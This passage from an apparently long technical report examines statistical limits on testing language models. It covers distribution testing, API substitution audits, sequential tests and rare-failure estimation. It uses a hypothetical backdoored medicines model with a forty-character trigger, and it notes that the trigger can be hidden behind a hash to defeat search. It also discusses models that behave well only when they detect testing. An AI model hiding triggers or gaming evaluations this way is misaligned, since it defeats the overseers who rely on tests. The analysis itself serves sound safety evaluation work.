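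Sometimes that many replies are enough, and sometimes a tester needs far more. Avital, Kontorovich and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions*, give a formula that covers both cases. If the target shows some behaviour at rate p and the model shows it at rate q, the total variation distance between m observations of each is, up to a constant factor, the smallest of

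1,  m|p − q|  and  √m |p − q| / √((p + q)(2 − p − q)).

The difference between the rates is 0.1 percentage points in every row of this table, which assumes that the tester knows both rates in advance:

| Target's rate | Model's rate | Replies needed for an advantage of one half |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | About 700 |
| 0.2% | 0.3% | About 4,500 |
| 50% | 50.1% | About 455,000 |

Suppose the model shows a behaviour at a rate e higher than the target does. If the target never shows it, a single occurrence identifies the model, so on the order of 1/e replies suffice. More are needed if the target shows it about half the time. Over m replies, the expected difference in counts is em, while random variation is of order √m, so the difference stands out only when m is at least of order 1/e².

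Testers can use this by choosing questions on which the systems rarely give the same reply. *SLICE* (2026) tested for secret switching between two language models, using prompts for which each model's most common reply was one the other almost never gave. One of the models, for example, tended to restate the task before answering. A single reply to such a prompt was strong evidence of which model had produced it.

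### When nobody knows where to look

All these figures assume that the tester knows which behaviour to count. To detect any difference at all, the tester has to compare whole distributions, and the number of samples needed then depends on the number of possible outcomes, k.

In the simplest version, identity testing, the tester has a complete description of the target's distribution and draws samples from the model. With high probability, it must accept if the two distributions are identical and reject if their total variation distance is at least e. This takes on the order of √k/e² samples, where k is the number of possible outputs. Agarwal, Singh and Thakkar (2025), in *Identity Testing for Stochastic Languages*, trace the history of this result and extend identity testing to strings of unlimited length by ignoring a tail of very unlikely strings.

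The square root comes from repeated outcomes. Suppose the medicines model fills in a checklist of 40 yes-or-no items for each patient, so there are 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible checklists. The target chooses uniformly among all of them, and the model chooses uniformly among a random half fixed in advance, so the total variation distance is one half. Until some checklist appears twice, the tester sees only a series of different random checklists in either case, and no amount of computing power will help tell the two apart. Repeats are unlikely before about a million samples. After five million, the target would have produced about 11 repeated pairs and the model about 23, which is enough to suspect a difference.

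At e = 10 percent, the general formula gives about 100 million checklists, ignoring constants. Strings of n bits have 2ⁿ possible outcomes, so the number of checklists needed is of order 2^(n/2)/e², which doubles with every two items added to the checklist. If the tester has only samples from the pharmacists instead of a full description of their behaviour, the number rises to about 2 billion.

Passing such a test is positive evidence, because the theorem guarantees high power against every difference of size e or more. However, the test is guaranteed to accept a model only if it is identical to the target, and no real model is. Canonne, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing*, calculate how many samples a tester needs to accept close models as well. If it must accept any model within e/2 of the target and reject any model at distance e or more, the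 number of samples rises to order k/(e² log k), or about 4 trillion for the checklists. Without extra samples, the tester can tolerate only a tiny distance, which here would be about one in a million.

These sample counts are worst cases, for targets that spread their probability over very many outcomes. Canonne and colleagues also show how the counts fall when the target concentrates on fewer outcomes. If the pharmacists used just 10,000 checklists about equally often, and the tester knew which ones, about 10,000 samples would be enough for identity testing at e = 10 percent. Real advice is probably closer to this than to random bits, but a company that relies on that assumption needs to check it for its own target.

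### Asking for the next word

Language models can be compared with fewer samples because they write a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens and draws one. A tester with the right access can give the model the beginning of a reply and see how the model would continue it.

Price, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models*, work out how many such queries it takes to estimate the total variation distance between two models' replies to within e. Let n be the length of the reply in tokens, and K the largest number of tokens that have a nonzero chance of coming next. One Qwen model has a vocabulary of 151,643 tokens, but its developers recommend drawing only from the 20 most likely ones, so K can be close to 20. The table shows the costs for n = 1,000, K =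 20 and e = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms:

| What a query returns | Order of queries | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| One next token, drawn at random | n²K/e² | 2 billion |
| The exact probability of every next token | n/e² | 100,000 |

By comparison, a tester with only complete replies might need a number of samples with more than 600 digits.

With exact probabilities the method is simple. The tester draws a reply x from the target and multiplies the probabilities of its tokens to get the chance that each system would write exactly that reply. It records

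1 − (model's probability of x)/(target's probability of x),

or zero if this is negative, and averages the results over many replies. The average converges to the total variation distance. For the three kinds of reply in the coupling example, the tester would record 1 − 0.60/0.70, or 1/7, whenever the target answered the question and zero otherwise. The target answers 70 percent of the time, so the average is 0.10, as it should be. Each recorded number lies between 0 and 1, so about 150 replies are enough to estimate the distance to within 0.1 with 90 percent confidence. With all constants included, that takes 450,000 queries for replies of 1,000 tokens.

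A tester that can only draw next tokens has to estimate each probability by asking the same question repeatedly. Small errors multiply over the length of the reply, so each position needs many repetitions. Price and colleagues reduce the number of repetitions by combining many rough estimates with a few careful ones. They prove that order n/e² is the best possible when the tester can see exact probabilities. When it can only draw tokens, their upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of about n, so a better method may exist.

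A company could use either method if its trusted target were an older language model, but not if the target is pharmacists, who cannot report the exact probability of their next word. The figures also apply only to replies to one prompt. A company could draw a new question for each reply and estimate the average distance over its patients' questions, but a rare trigger would barely change that average.

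Price and colleagues also compared two popular programs for running language models, vLLM and SGLang, using identical weights for a small Qwen model. For one prompt and replies of 500 tokens, the estimated total variation distance was 0.586. It fell to 0.363 or 0.423 when they recalculated the probabilities for the same replies in batches of other sizes. Small numerical differences had accumulated over hundreds of tokens, and the programs sometimes ranked different tokens among the 20 most likely. A sensitive enough test can therefore reject a model that differs from its target only in the software that runs it.

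### Choosing a kernel

A tester with a small number of complete replies has to give up on detecting every difference. A common choice is a test based on the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It uses a kernel, a rule that scores how similar two replies are. If replies from the same system are more alike, on average, than replies from different systems, the systems must differ. With x and x′ for two independent replies from the target and y and y′ for two from the model, and k(x, y) for the similarity score, the definition is

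MMD = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y).

Choosing a kernel means choosing a class of testers. Each kernel corresponds to a list of features of a reply, and the MMD is the squared distance between the two systems' average features. Its square root is the largest difference in average score that any tester can find if it scores replies by a weighted sum of these features, with squared weights that add up to at most 1. So when the MMD is small, none of these testers can find a large difference between the systems' average scores, but a tester that uses other features might. If the only feature is whether the reply is a refusal, the square root of the MMD is the difference in refusal rates.

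Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) compared several kernels for text in *Model Equality Testing*. One gives a score of 1 if two replies are identical and 0 otherwise. With unlimited data it would detect any difference, but long replies almost never repeat, so a small sample usually contains no matches. Their preferred kernel counts the positions at which two replies have the same token. It needs far less data but misses some differences. Suppose one system replies "take two" half the time and "avoid four" the other half, while another replies "take four" and "avoid two" equally often. Both systems produce each word at each position at the same rate, so the MMD is zero even though their advice is opposite.

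A kernel based on meaning misses other differences. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, convert replies into lists of numbers meant to represent their meaning, and compare those. Their test is designed to ignore changes of wording that don't change the meaning. They state that a failure to reject shows only that the test detected no shift in meaning by the chosen measure, not that the two distributions of text are identical.

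### Auditing the models that companies serve

Researchers have used these tests to check whether companies serve the models they advertise. Customers usually reach a model through an API, a service that receives their questions and returns replies. A provider can secretly run a cheaper version, such as a quantized one, whose weights are rounded to fewer bits. The advertised model is the target here, and the version behind the API is the model under test.

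Gao and colleagues were the first to treat this as a two-sample testing problem for language models. They asked five models to continue 25 Wikipedia passages in several languages, with up to 50 tokens per reply, and compared the replies with those of altered versions. Some versions were quantized, and another had a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies machine-written text. With an average of 10 samples per prompt and a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the position-matching test had a median power of 77.4 percent. It was much weaker against versions with 16-bit weights, which are very close to the full-precision originals. The test had a better than even chance of detecting a small amount of extra training in one Llama model, even when the model was trained on computer code and tested on Wikipedia text.

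Gao and colleagues then tested 31 services from nine providers in the summer of 2024, each offering one of four Llama models. They accepted either full-precision or 16-bit weights as genuine and set the false-alarm rate at 1 percent. The test flagged 11 of the 31, and each audit cost less than a dollar. One provider's version was about as far from the original Llama model as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. The other 20 services passed, which is more informative than usual because the test's power against certain alterations was known. But on programming problems, the measured distance correlated only moderately with differences in accuracy, so a rejection does not show how much worse a service is.

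A dishonest provider could notice an auditor sending the same prompt ten times and answer those requests with the genuine model. The rank-based test of Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, avoids this by sending each prompt only once, using ordinary questions from real users. The auditor runs a genuine copy of the model locally and generates 100 replies to each prompt. The auditor then scores every reply, including the API's, by how predictable its tokens are under the genuine model, and ranks the API's reply among the local ones. If the API runs the same model, its reply is equally likely to fall at any rank. Too many API replies near the top, the bottom or the middle indicate a different model.

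Zhu and colleagues compared the tests using 100 API calls each, with a simulated provider replacing anywhere from none to all of the replies. Averaged over these substitution levels, the rank-based test's power against a 4-bit version of Gemma was 39 percent, compared with 21 percent for the MMD test. The rank-based test did better in three of the four quantization cases where any test worked reasonably well, and in all six cases where the provider had added hidden instructions to break the model's safety rules. No test reliably detected 8-bit versions of Gemma or Mistral. With one real service, the MMD test rejected every time because the replies lacked a leading space, while the rank-based test rarely rejected.

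The rank-based test requires running a genuine copy of the model locally, so it works only for models with public weights. Zhu and colleagues also did not test it against a provider who knows the method and sends the genuine model only the prompts most likely to reveal a difference.

Later audits choose more carefully what the tester looks at. *AgentProv* (2026) offers a model several tools that do the same job and compares how often it picks each one, on the theory that harmless changes to a service's instructions will alter the model's wording more than its choice of tools. Miao (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, asked simple questions with a fixed set of answers, but found that changes to a service's settings could still make the test reject an unchanged model. Auditors can do much better if an API reports token probabilities. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025),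 in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, detected a single step of extra training from just one output token per request, at a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods.

### Tests that can stop at any time

The tests so far fix the number of samples in advance, but auditors often look at the first results, follow up anything suspicious, and stop when they have seen enough. This makes an ordinary test unreliable. If an auditor recalculates the result after every reply and stops at the first rejection, the test will eventually reject a good model.

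An anytime-valid test limits the false-alarm rate no matter how often the auditor checks the results. The auditor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets against the null hypothesis on each new result. The bets must be designed so that none increases the stake on average if that hypothesis is true. In that case, the stake has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, so an auditor who rejects the hypothesis at that point has a false-alarm rate of at most 5 percent. Statisticians call the running stake an e-process.

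For example, suppose the null hypothesis is that the medicines model gives acceptable replies at least 90 percent of the time in every large group of patients, and the auditor suspects that the true rate in some group is 70 percent. Each bad reply multiplies the stake by 0.3/0.1 = 3, and each good one multiplies it by 0.7/0.9, about 0.78. If the model's replies are acceptable exactly 90 percent of the time, the average multiplier is 0.9 × (0.7/0.9) + 0.1 × 3 = 1, so the bet is fair. Three bad replies in a row raise the stake from 1 to 27, and the auditor can stop and reject the null hypothesis. The auditor may also switch to a different group after any reply, as long as the choice depends only on earlier results.

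Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, use this method to let an audit end in either a failure or a pass. For a pass, they test a second null hypothesis, that the auditor's strategy will find a group with poor results within a fixed budget of samples and keep finding poor results from then on. If they reject this hypothesis, the model passes this particular audit. An auditor can fail the model as soon as the evidence is strong enough, but Zhou and colleagues prove that, before the budget runs out, no valid test can declare a pass with more power than its false-alarm rate, because the auditor might still be about to find a problem.

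They also prove that a pass establishes good performance in every sufficiently large group only if the auditor's strategy would eventually find a bad group whenever one exists. In their experiments with simulated faults, auditors that followed a fixed plan often passed faulty models. Auditors that learned from each result did better, and one that already knew the fault's location needed only about 15 to 25 observations.

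A second experiment examined a language-model system that extracts information about patients' lives, such as whether they have stable housing, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human reviewers 88 percent of the time overall, but the rate ranged from 58 to 100 percent across categories. The adaptive auditor received no category labels, yet it learned to concentrate on the categories where the system did worst.

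Sequential tests can also end without an answer. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) simulated a service that sent 30 percent of requests to a different system. Its e-process stopped early when the two systems were easy to tell apart, and raised a false alarm in fewer than 1 percent of honest runs. When the substitute differed only slightly, the test detected it within 200 queries in about 1 percent of runs. The paper treats the remaining runs as undecided rather than as passes.

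Zhou and colleagues' guarantee applies only to groups above a stated size, which was 5 percent of all inputs in their experiments. Patients who type one particular forty-character string would be a far smaller group, and the null hypothesis could still be true even if the model failed all of them.

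## Behaviours too rare to appear in a test

An audit can find nothing wrong in thousands of replies and still miss rare failures. If the medicines model recommends a fatal dose once in a million replies, most audits won't include one of those replies, but a popular service using the model will send them repeatedly.

### What a clean record supports

Suppose each reply is fatal with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that m replies are all safe is (1 − p)ᵐ, which is at most exp(−pm). This bound falls to 5 percent when pm equals ln 20, or about 3. If p were above 3/m, the test would have produced at least one fatal reply more than 95 percent of the time. So after m safe replies, the company can say with 95 percent confidence that p is below about 3/m.

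Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-sided version, which also allows for errors in the other direction and gives about 3.7/m. In one of the paper's experiments, Microsoft's Phi-4 model gave about a dozen replies to a prompt, none of them harmful, but this showed only that the rate of harmful replies to that prompt was below 26.4 percent.

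| Clean trials | Rate supported with 95 percent confidence | Failures allowed in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | Below 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 3 million | Below 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | Below 1 in a billion | 1 |

Reviewing three million trials at a minute per reply would take one person 25 years of full-time work. Even if the reviewer found no failures, that result would still be compatible with 1,000 fatal doses in a billion uses. People already query language models billions of times a day, according to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026).

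In general, m clean trials allow up to 3N/m expected failures over N uses. To lower that limit to one, the company needs three clean trials for every future use, so the test has to be larger than the deployment. The bound assumes that the failure rate is the same in testing and in use, and that reviewers notice every failure. If they catch only one in ten, the limit on the failure rate rises from 3/m to 30/m.

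### The same problem in aircraft software

Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli, who worked at a NASA research centre, considered systems whose probability of failure had to be between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ for a mission of one to ten hours. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets a limit of 10⁻⁹ for a one-hour mission takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure. That is about 340,000 years on one test rig, or 340 years on a thousand.

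They concluded that statistical methods cannot feasibly establish such reliability. Reliability growth models, which extrapolate from how failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs, also require excessive testing.

Engineers can also have separate teams write several versions of a program, so that if one version fails, another may still work. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, and they fail independently, they will fail together only once in 10 billion hours. Butler and Finelli identify independence as the key assumption. Two teams can misread the same line of a specification, and confirming by experiment that joint failures are that rare would take as much testing as before. A company that uses one AI model to check another faces the same difficulty, especially if both were trained on similar data.

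Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion about testing, reliability growth models and arguments from good engineering practice. Combining these kinds of evidence seemed to let engineers demonstrate higher reliability, but not ultrahigh reliability.

### Why a small distance is not enough

A proof that the model is close to its target in total variation distance would not solve the problem. Suppose the pharmacists never recommend a fatal dose, and the model behaves exactly like them except that it recommends one with probability e. The total variation distance is then e. If e is one in a million, the distance is very small, but it still allows the same 1,000 deaths in a billion uses.

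Total variation distance is an additive measure: it limits how much probability the model can add to an event. A multiplicative guarantee instead limits the ratio. It says that for some number c and every event A,

model's probability of A ≤ c × target's probability of A.

If the target never does something, the model never does it either. If the target does it once in a trillion replies and c is 10, the model does it at most once in 100 billion.

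In the table of three kinds of reply at the start of this report, the largest ratio is 0.15/0.10, so c is 1.5. c can be modest even when the two systems are easy to tell apart. Suppose the pharmacists ask for more detail in 10 percent of cases and the model always does. Then c is 10 and the total variation distance is 0.9. A tester would reject this model after a few replies, even though the model only does things the pharmacists do fairly often. So a model can fail a comparison and still have the guarantee that matters for catastrophes, and it can also pass without having that guarantee.

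### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor designed the quantilizer, a type of agent that has a multiplicative guarantee by construction. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of her work, describes the kind of failure she wanted to avoid, in which a system whose only aim is to make money on the stock market ignores whether it causes a crash.

A quantilizer starts from a trusted source of actions, such as the trades a cautious human trader might make. It ranks the trades by expected profit, keeps the top fraction q of them, measured by the trader's probability, and picks one at random, in proportion to how likely the trader is to make it. If the trader makes trade a with probability P(a), the quantilizer makes it with probability P(a)/q if it is in the top fraction, and 0 otherwise. The quantilizer is therefore at most 1/q times as likely as the trader to make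 any given trade.

Now let C(a) be the harm an action does, which can be zero but not negative. Multiplying each probability by the harm and adding up gives

quantilizer's expected harm ≤ (1/q) × trader's expected harm.

With q at 1 percent, the factor is 100. If the trader's choices would cause a crash once in a billion decisions, the quantilizer's would do so at most once in 10 million. This limit holds even if the designer doesn't know which actions are harmful. It also holds however large the harm could be, whereas the additive bound on average loss requires a maximum. The quantilizer has the highest expected profit of any agent that stays within the same ratio, because it gives the most profitable actions the maximum probability under that ratio.

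The worst case is realistic. If every trade that causes a crash is also very profitable, they will all be in the top 1 percent, and crashes will be 100 times as likely. The ratio also grows when harm requires several decisions. If a crash takes five unusual trades in a row and the agent quantilizes each one separately with q at 10 percent, the bound on the ratio for the whole sequence is 10⁵. If the trusted source is a learned model of the trader, the guarantee is relative to that model, including its mistakes.

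### Why samples cannot confirm a ratio

Suppose a tester has m replies and wants to confirm that c is at most 10. One model is identical to the target. Another differs only in that, with probability 1/(100m), it gives a fatal reply that the target never gives. By the coupling bound, no tester can tell these models apart from m replies with an advantage above 1 percent. Yet c is 1 for the first model and infinite for the second. Increasing m doesn't help, because there is always another model with a rarer fault.

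The assurance has to come from how the system works. If the target is an older language model whose exact probabilities the company can calculate, the company can release the new model's reply only when the new model was at most c times as likely as the target to produce it, and otherwise send a fresh reply from the target. No reply is then more than c + 1 times as likely as it would be from the target. But small differences multiply over a long reply. If the new model gives each of 200 tokens just 10 percent more probability than the target does, the ratio is nearly 200 million. A strict limit would therefore replace most of the new model's replies with the target's.

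A secure cryptographic scheme might limit an attacker's advantage to 2⁻¹²⁸. Supporting a failure rate that low by testing alone would take about 10³⁹ trials without a failure, which at a billion trials per second would take about two trillion times the age of the universe. Cryptographers rely on proofs instead, but nobody has a comparable argument for the behaviour of a trained language model.

### Forecasting from near misses

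*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to estimate rare risks without waiting for failures. A query can come close to causing a failure even if the reply is harmless, so the paper defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a random reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Most queries in a test might have tiny elicitation probabilities, but the largest probabilities tend to grow in a regular way with the number of queries.

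Suppose that, among 1,000 test queries, the threshold for the top 1 in 100 is an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and for the top 1 in 1,000 it is 10⁻⁴. Making the query ten times rarer has multiplied the exponent by two thirds. If that pattern continues, the thresholds are:

| Position among queries | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁶ (measured) |
| Top 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ (measured) |
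| Top 1 in 10,000 | About 0.2 percent (forecast) |
| Top 1 in 100,000 | About 1.7 percent (forecast) |
| Top 1 in a million | About 6.5 percent (forecast) |

Jones and colleagues convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and plot it against the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, gives reasons to expect the highest scores to fall on a straight line. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

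They tested the method with requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, generating 100,000 queries for each. Using 100 to 1,000 of these, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. For efficiency, they mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful reply. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time and too low 34 percent of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72 percent of the time.

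The forecasts also did well on a different kind of risk. Jones and colleagues wrote 100,000 sets of instructions for AI assistants in various jobs and asked the assistants multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying their own weights elsewhere. The forecast of the highest probability of a misaligned answer was off by 5 percentage points on average. The questions were artificial, and a model's answers might not match what it would do when acting freely.

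The forecast makes up for the missing samples by assuming that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries and that the line stays straight. Because there are only ten points, the forecast depends on which queries happen to be in the test. Jones and colleagues checked it for deployments up to about a thousand times the size of the test. They expect it to extend to billions of queries, but checking this directly would be too expensive.

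Extrapolation fails for the forty-character string. The medicines model and a copy without the trigger have the same elicitation probabilities on every ordinary question, so they get the same forecast. But the string makes the medicines model disclose patients' records every time. No ordinary question elicits even part of this response, so there is nothing to extrapolate from.

### Sampling from an unsafe version

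Forecasts like these need good estimates of each elicitation probability, and repeated sampling is slow. Angell and colleagues asked five language models 313 harmful questions. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each question once with its most likely words, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6 percent of the questions. When the researchers drew 10,000 random replies per question, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74 percent.

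Importance sampling reduces the number of replies a tester needs to estimate how often a rare behaviour occurs. Suppose a model writes a certain harmful reply once in 10,000 attempts, while an unsafe version of it does so half the time. The tester samples from the unsafe version and gives each such reply a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. Half the samples have this weight and the rest count as zero, so the average is 0.0001, the original model's true rate. A few dozen samples give a reasonable estimate, whereas sampling the original model would take tens of thousands.

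Angell and colleagues create the unsafe version by comparing the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, on harmful and harmless examples. They then add the average difference to the activations while the model writes, which makes harmful replies more likely. Their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but needed only a tenth to a twentieth as many samples. With 500 replies, they could estimate probabilities around one in 10,000.

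They also found that rewording a question can greatly change the risk of a harmful reply. For one question to Phi-4, the estimated probability was 5 in a trillion, but one of 25 ordinary rewordings raised it to 1.5 in 1,000. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore weak evidence about the risk when the next user asks the same thing in different words.

Angell and colleagues then used estimates from 30 percent of 7,725 reworded questions to predict the worst cases among the rest, with good results. But they split the rewordings at random, and each original question had 25 versions. Almost every question in the second group would have had another version of the same question in the first, so this was a fairly easy test of prediction on unseen questions.

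The method assumes that the unsafe version writes the original model's harmful replies often enough for the tester to see them. Angell and colleagues mix in the original model so that no reply becomes impossible, but a possible reply can still be too rare to turn up. If the unsafe version readily insults people but almost never leaks records, a few hundred samples will usually give an estimated leak risk of zero. The method also needs the model's weights and an automatic judge, and a sufficiently capable misaligned model might cause harm that the judge misses. Most importantly, the method estimates the risk for a given question, so better sampling of the replies can't reveal a trigger that nobody included among the questions.

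Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model but regularly shift effort towards unfinished replies that seem likely to end in failure. This needs no unsafe version of the model, but it depends on failures giving some early sign.

Nazeri and colleagues search the tree of possible continuations for harmful replies and add up the exact probabilities of those they find. The total can't exceed the true rate, however badly the search performs. For one question about explosives, ordinary sampling from a small Llama model found no harmful replies and put the rate between zero and 5.2 percent. The search, which counted any reply containing certain words as harmful, proved that the rate was at least 4 in 10 million. This lower bound is enough to show that a model will fail at scale, but the search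 does not reduce the upper bound, so it can't show that a model is safe.

### Estimating rare outputs from activations

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, study risks from rare inputs. They gave random strings to three small language models and tried to estimate how often each would choose a particular next token. They selected tokens whose true rates, measured on about 4.3 billion inputs, were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 model runs, so ordinary sampling would probably not produce even one case.

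Two of the methods use importance sampling, which means searching for inputs that produce the token and then correcting for how unusual those inputs are. Two others fit a pattern to the model's internal or output values on ordinary inputs and extend it to rare cases. The better of these, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, recombines signals from different inputs. Suppose an output occurs when two independent internal signals are both high, and each is high in one input out of 10,000. In 65,536 inputs, each signal is high about six or seven times, but the two are probably never high together. Pairing every value of the first signal with every value of the second gives about 4.3 billion combinations, and both signals are high in about 43 of them. This gives the correct rate of one in 100 million, even if no input in the sample produced the output.

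Importance sampling was the most accurate method in these experiments, followed by recombination. However, Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's results with a correction fitted using the true rates, which a company would not have. Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the comparison without this correction in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no suitable input and returned zero, while recombination tended to overestimate. In an audit for catastrophes, an estimate of zero is more dangerous than one that is too high.

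Parulekar and Liu's own method estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. It starts with many sets of activations, keeps those closest to producing the chosen token, makes varied copies of them, and repeats. If each stage keeps a tenth, nine stages reach a probability of one in a billion. The estimates were closer to the true rates on average than those from recombination, but they varied more from token to token, and some were far too low.

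Both activation methods replace missing samples with an assumption about how activations behave. Recombination assumes that two parts of the activations are independent, although the procedure guarantees only that they are uncorrelated. Parulekar and Liu assume that rare activations follow a particular family of curves fitted to ordinary activations, and they traced some of their worst underestimates to a poor fit. Their method can also find activations that no actual text would produce. They describe its estimates as diagnostic evidence, not certification. The experiments cover only models with one to four layers.

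A trigger could easily violate either assumption. Suppose the forty-character string turns on an internal signal that stays at zero for every other input. The sample then contains no high values to recombine and no variation to fit a curve to, so both methods could estimate the rate of disclosure as zero.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, go further and run no inputs through the network. They start from a mathematical description of the inputs and use the weights to calculate how their averages, correlations and higher-order statistics change at each layer. For sufficiently wide networks, this takes much less compute than sampling to reach the same accuracy, and the advantage grows as events become rarer. But the theorems and main experiments concern simple networks with random weights. These networks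 have no learned structure, and a few summary statistics could miss a learned trigger.

These methods also need an input distribution that includes the trigger. Wu and Hilton suggest testing for deceptive alignment with a distribution that gives every possible real-world input some probability, however small. There are about 10⁷⁹ possible strings of 40 keyboard characters, so even a perfect method would report a disclosure rate of about 10⁻⁷⁹ on random strings of that length. The company would have to distinguish that rate from zero, and would still not know how often someone would type the trigger in practice.

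### Searching for bad inputs

Adversarial search looks for inputs that make the model fail, rather than measuring how often it fails. One common method starts with a random prompt, uses the model's weights to calculate which token change would most increase the probability of a chosen bad output, makes that change, and repeats. People and other language models can also search by rewriting prompts that almost worked.

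A successful search proves that a failure exists, a possibility that millions of clean random trials could not rule out, but it does not show how often the failure will occur. Jones and colleagues point out that a search can find failures too rare ever to come up in use, and can miss others because it tries the wrong kinds of input or gets stuck. If the tester can calculate how likely each input is under both the search and normal use, they can use importance sampling to estimate the failure rate from the results. Wu and Hilton explain that obtaining such an estimate is at least as hard as finding a failure, because the estimate is zero if the search finds none.

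A model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input illustrates the limit of searching for rare outputs. The hash is a scrambled code that nobody knows how to reverse, so finding an input that produces one particular code is infeasible. But estimating that code's probability is easy, because the codes behave like random numbers and each of the 2²⁵⁶ codes is about equally likely. Knowing how the model works is more useful here than any amount of searching.

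Searching for a behaviour too rare to appear in samples relies on clues in the model's responses. If each correct character in the forty-character string made disclosure slightly more likely, a tester could find the characters one at a time, in at most 3,800 attempts with 95 characters to choose from. If the model responds only to the complete string, the tester may have to try all of the roughly 10⁷⁹ possible strings. A supplier can ensure this by making the model compare a hash of the input with a stored code, so that a string with 39 correct characters gets the same response as one with none.

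## When test conditions differ from deployment

The comparisons so far concern whether a tester can tell the model from the pharmacists. How much a pass shows also depends on whether the model can tell a test from real use. If it can, it might answer like a pharmacist during the test and differently once patients start writing to it. Here the model is in the tester's position, and its samples are the prompts it receives.

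A model shows evaluation awareness if its behaviour depends on cues that it is being tested. The cue might be an oddly tidy medical history, a hospital that doesn't exist, or a question that resembles a published exam. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, distinguishes two causes. The model may be fragile. For example, if its training questions always gave doses in milligrams, it may go wrong when a patient writes "half a tablet". Or the model may be strategic, using the cue to pursue different aims in testing and in deployment. A fragile model and a strategic one can behave identically during the test, so the test alone can't distinguish them.

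Indistinguishability can also help the company here. Let h again be the check for harmful replies. Running the model on a prompt and applying h to its reply outputs 0 or 1, so the two together are a tester of prompts. Suppose no tester with that much computing power can tell test prompts from real ones with an advantage above 0.1 percent, which is the hard part to show. The rate of harm that h recognises then changes by at most 0.1 percentage points between test and deployment. The earlier bound put the model's rate in tests at no more than 0.3 percent, so its rate in deployment is at most 0.4 percent. This holds even for a model that is trying to deceive its testers, because the model's deception must also be computed within that limit.

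### What Santos-Grueiro's theorem assumes

Santos-Grueiro considers a set of hypotheses about a model, each of which specifies how it would behave in every possible conversation. The theorem has three premises:

1. **Finite testing.** The tester sees the model's behaviour only in a limited set of conversations.
2. **Sensitivity to cues.** Under some of the hypotheses, the model's behaviour can depend on cues that are correlated with the test.
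3. **Hidden divergence.** Two of the hypotheses predict the same behaviour in every conversation the test can include, and different behaviour elsewhere.

No test confined to those conversations can determine which of the two hypotheses is true. The probability of any transcript is the product of the probabilities of the tester's messages and the model's replies. The replies have the same probabilities under both hypotheses, so every transcript does too. A tester who sees only transcripts therefore has zero advantage, regardless of computing power or the number of repetitions.

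This proof relies almost entirely on hidden divergence. Finite testing and sensitivity to cues mainly explain why we might expect hidden divergence to occur. The medicines model with its forty-character string already satisfies this condition, without any cue that a test is under way. Cues make the problem worse. A company can hope that nobody ever types the string, but if the model responds to signs that it is in real use, its untested behaviour could appear in ordinary conversations and reach most patients. More tests of the same kind would not help, since they would contain the same cue.

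Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a simulated agent that has to cross a grid containing fatal lava. Blue guardrails surround the bridge in all 1,000 test layouts but only half the time in deployment. One possible agent avoids lava with or without guardrails. Another relies on the guardrails to find its way and fails when they are missing. A third takes the safe path when it sees many guardrails and otherwise risks a shortcut to save steps. All three would cross safely in every test. Testing layouts without guardrails could expose the two unsafe agents, but the tester would have to suspect that guardrails matter.

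### How much a cue allows behaviour to change

If prompts carry very little information about the setting, behaviour cannot change much between settings. To measure that information, suppose a fair coin decides whether the model receives a test prompt or a deployment prompt. The mutual information I is the average amount that the prompt reveals about the coin. It is zero if the prompt reveals nothing, and ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, if the prompt always gives the setting away. (A nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits.)

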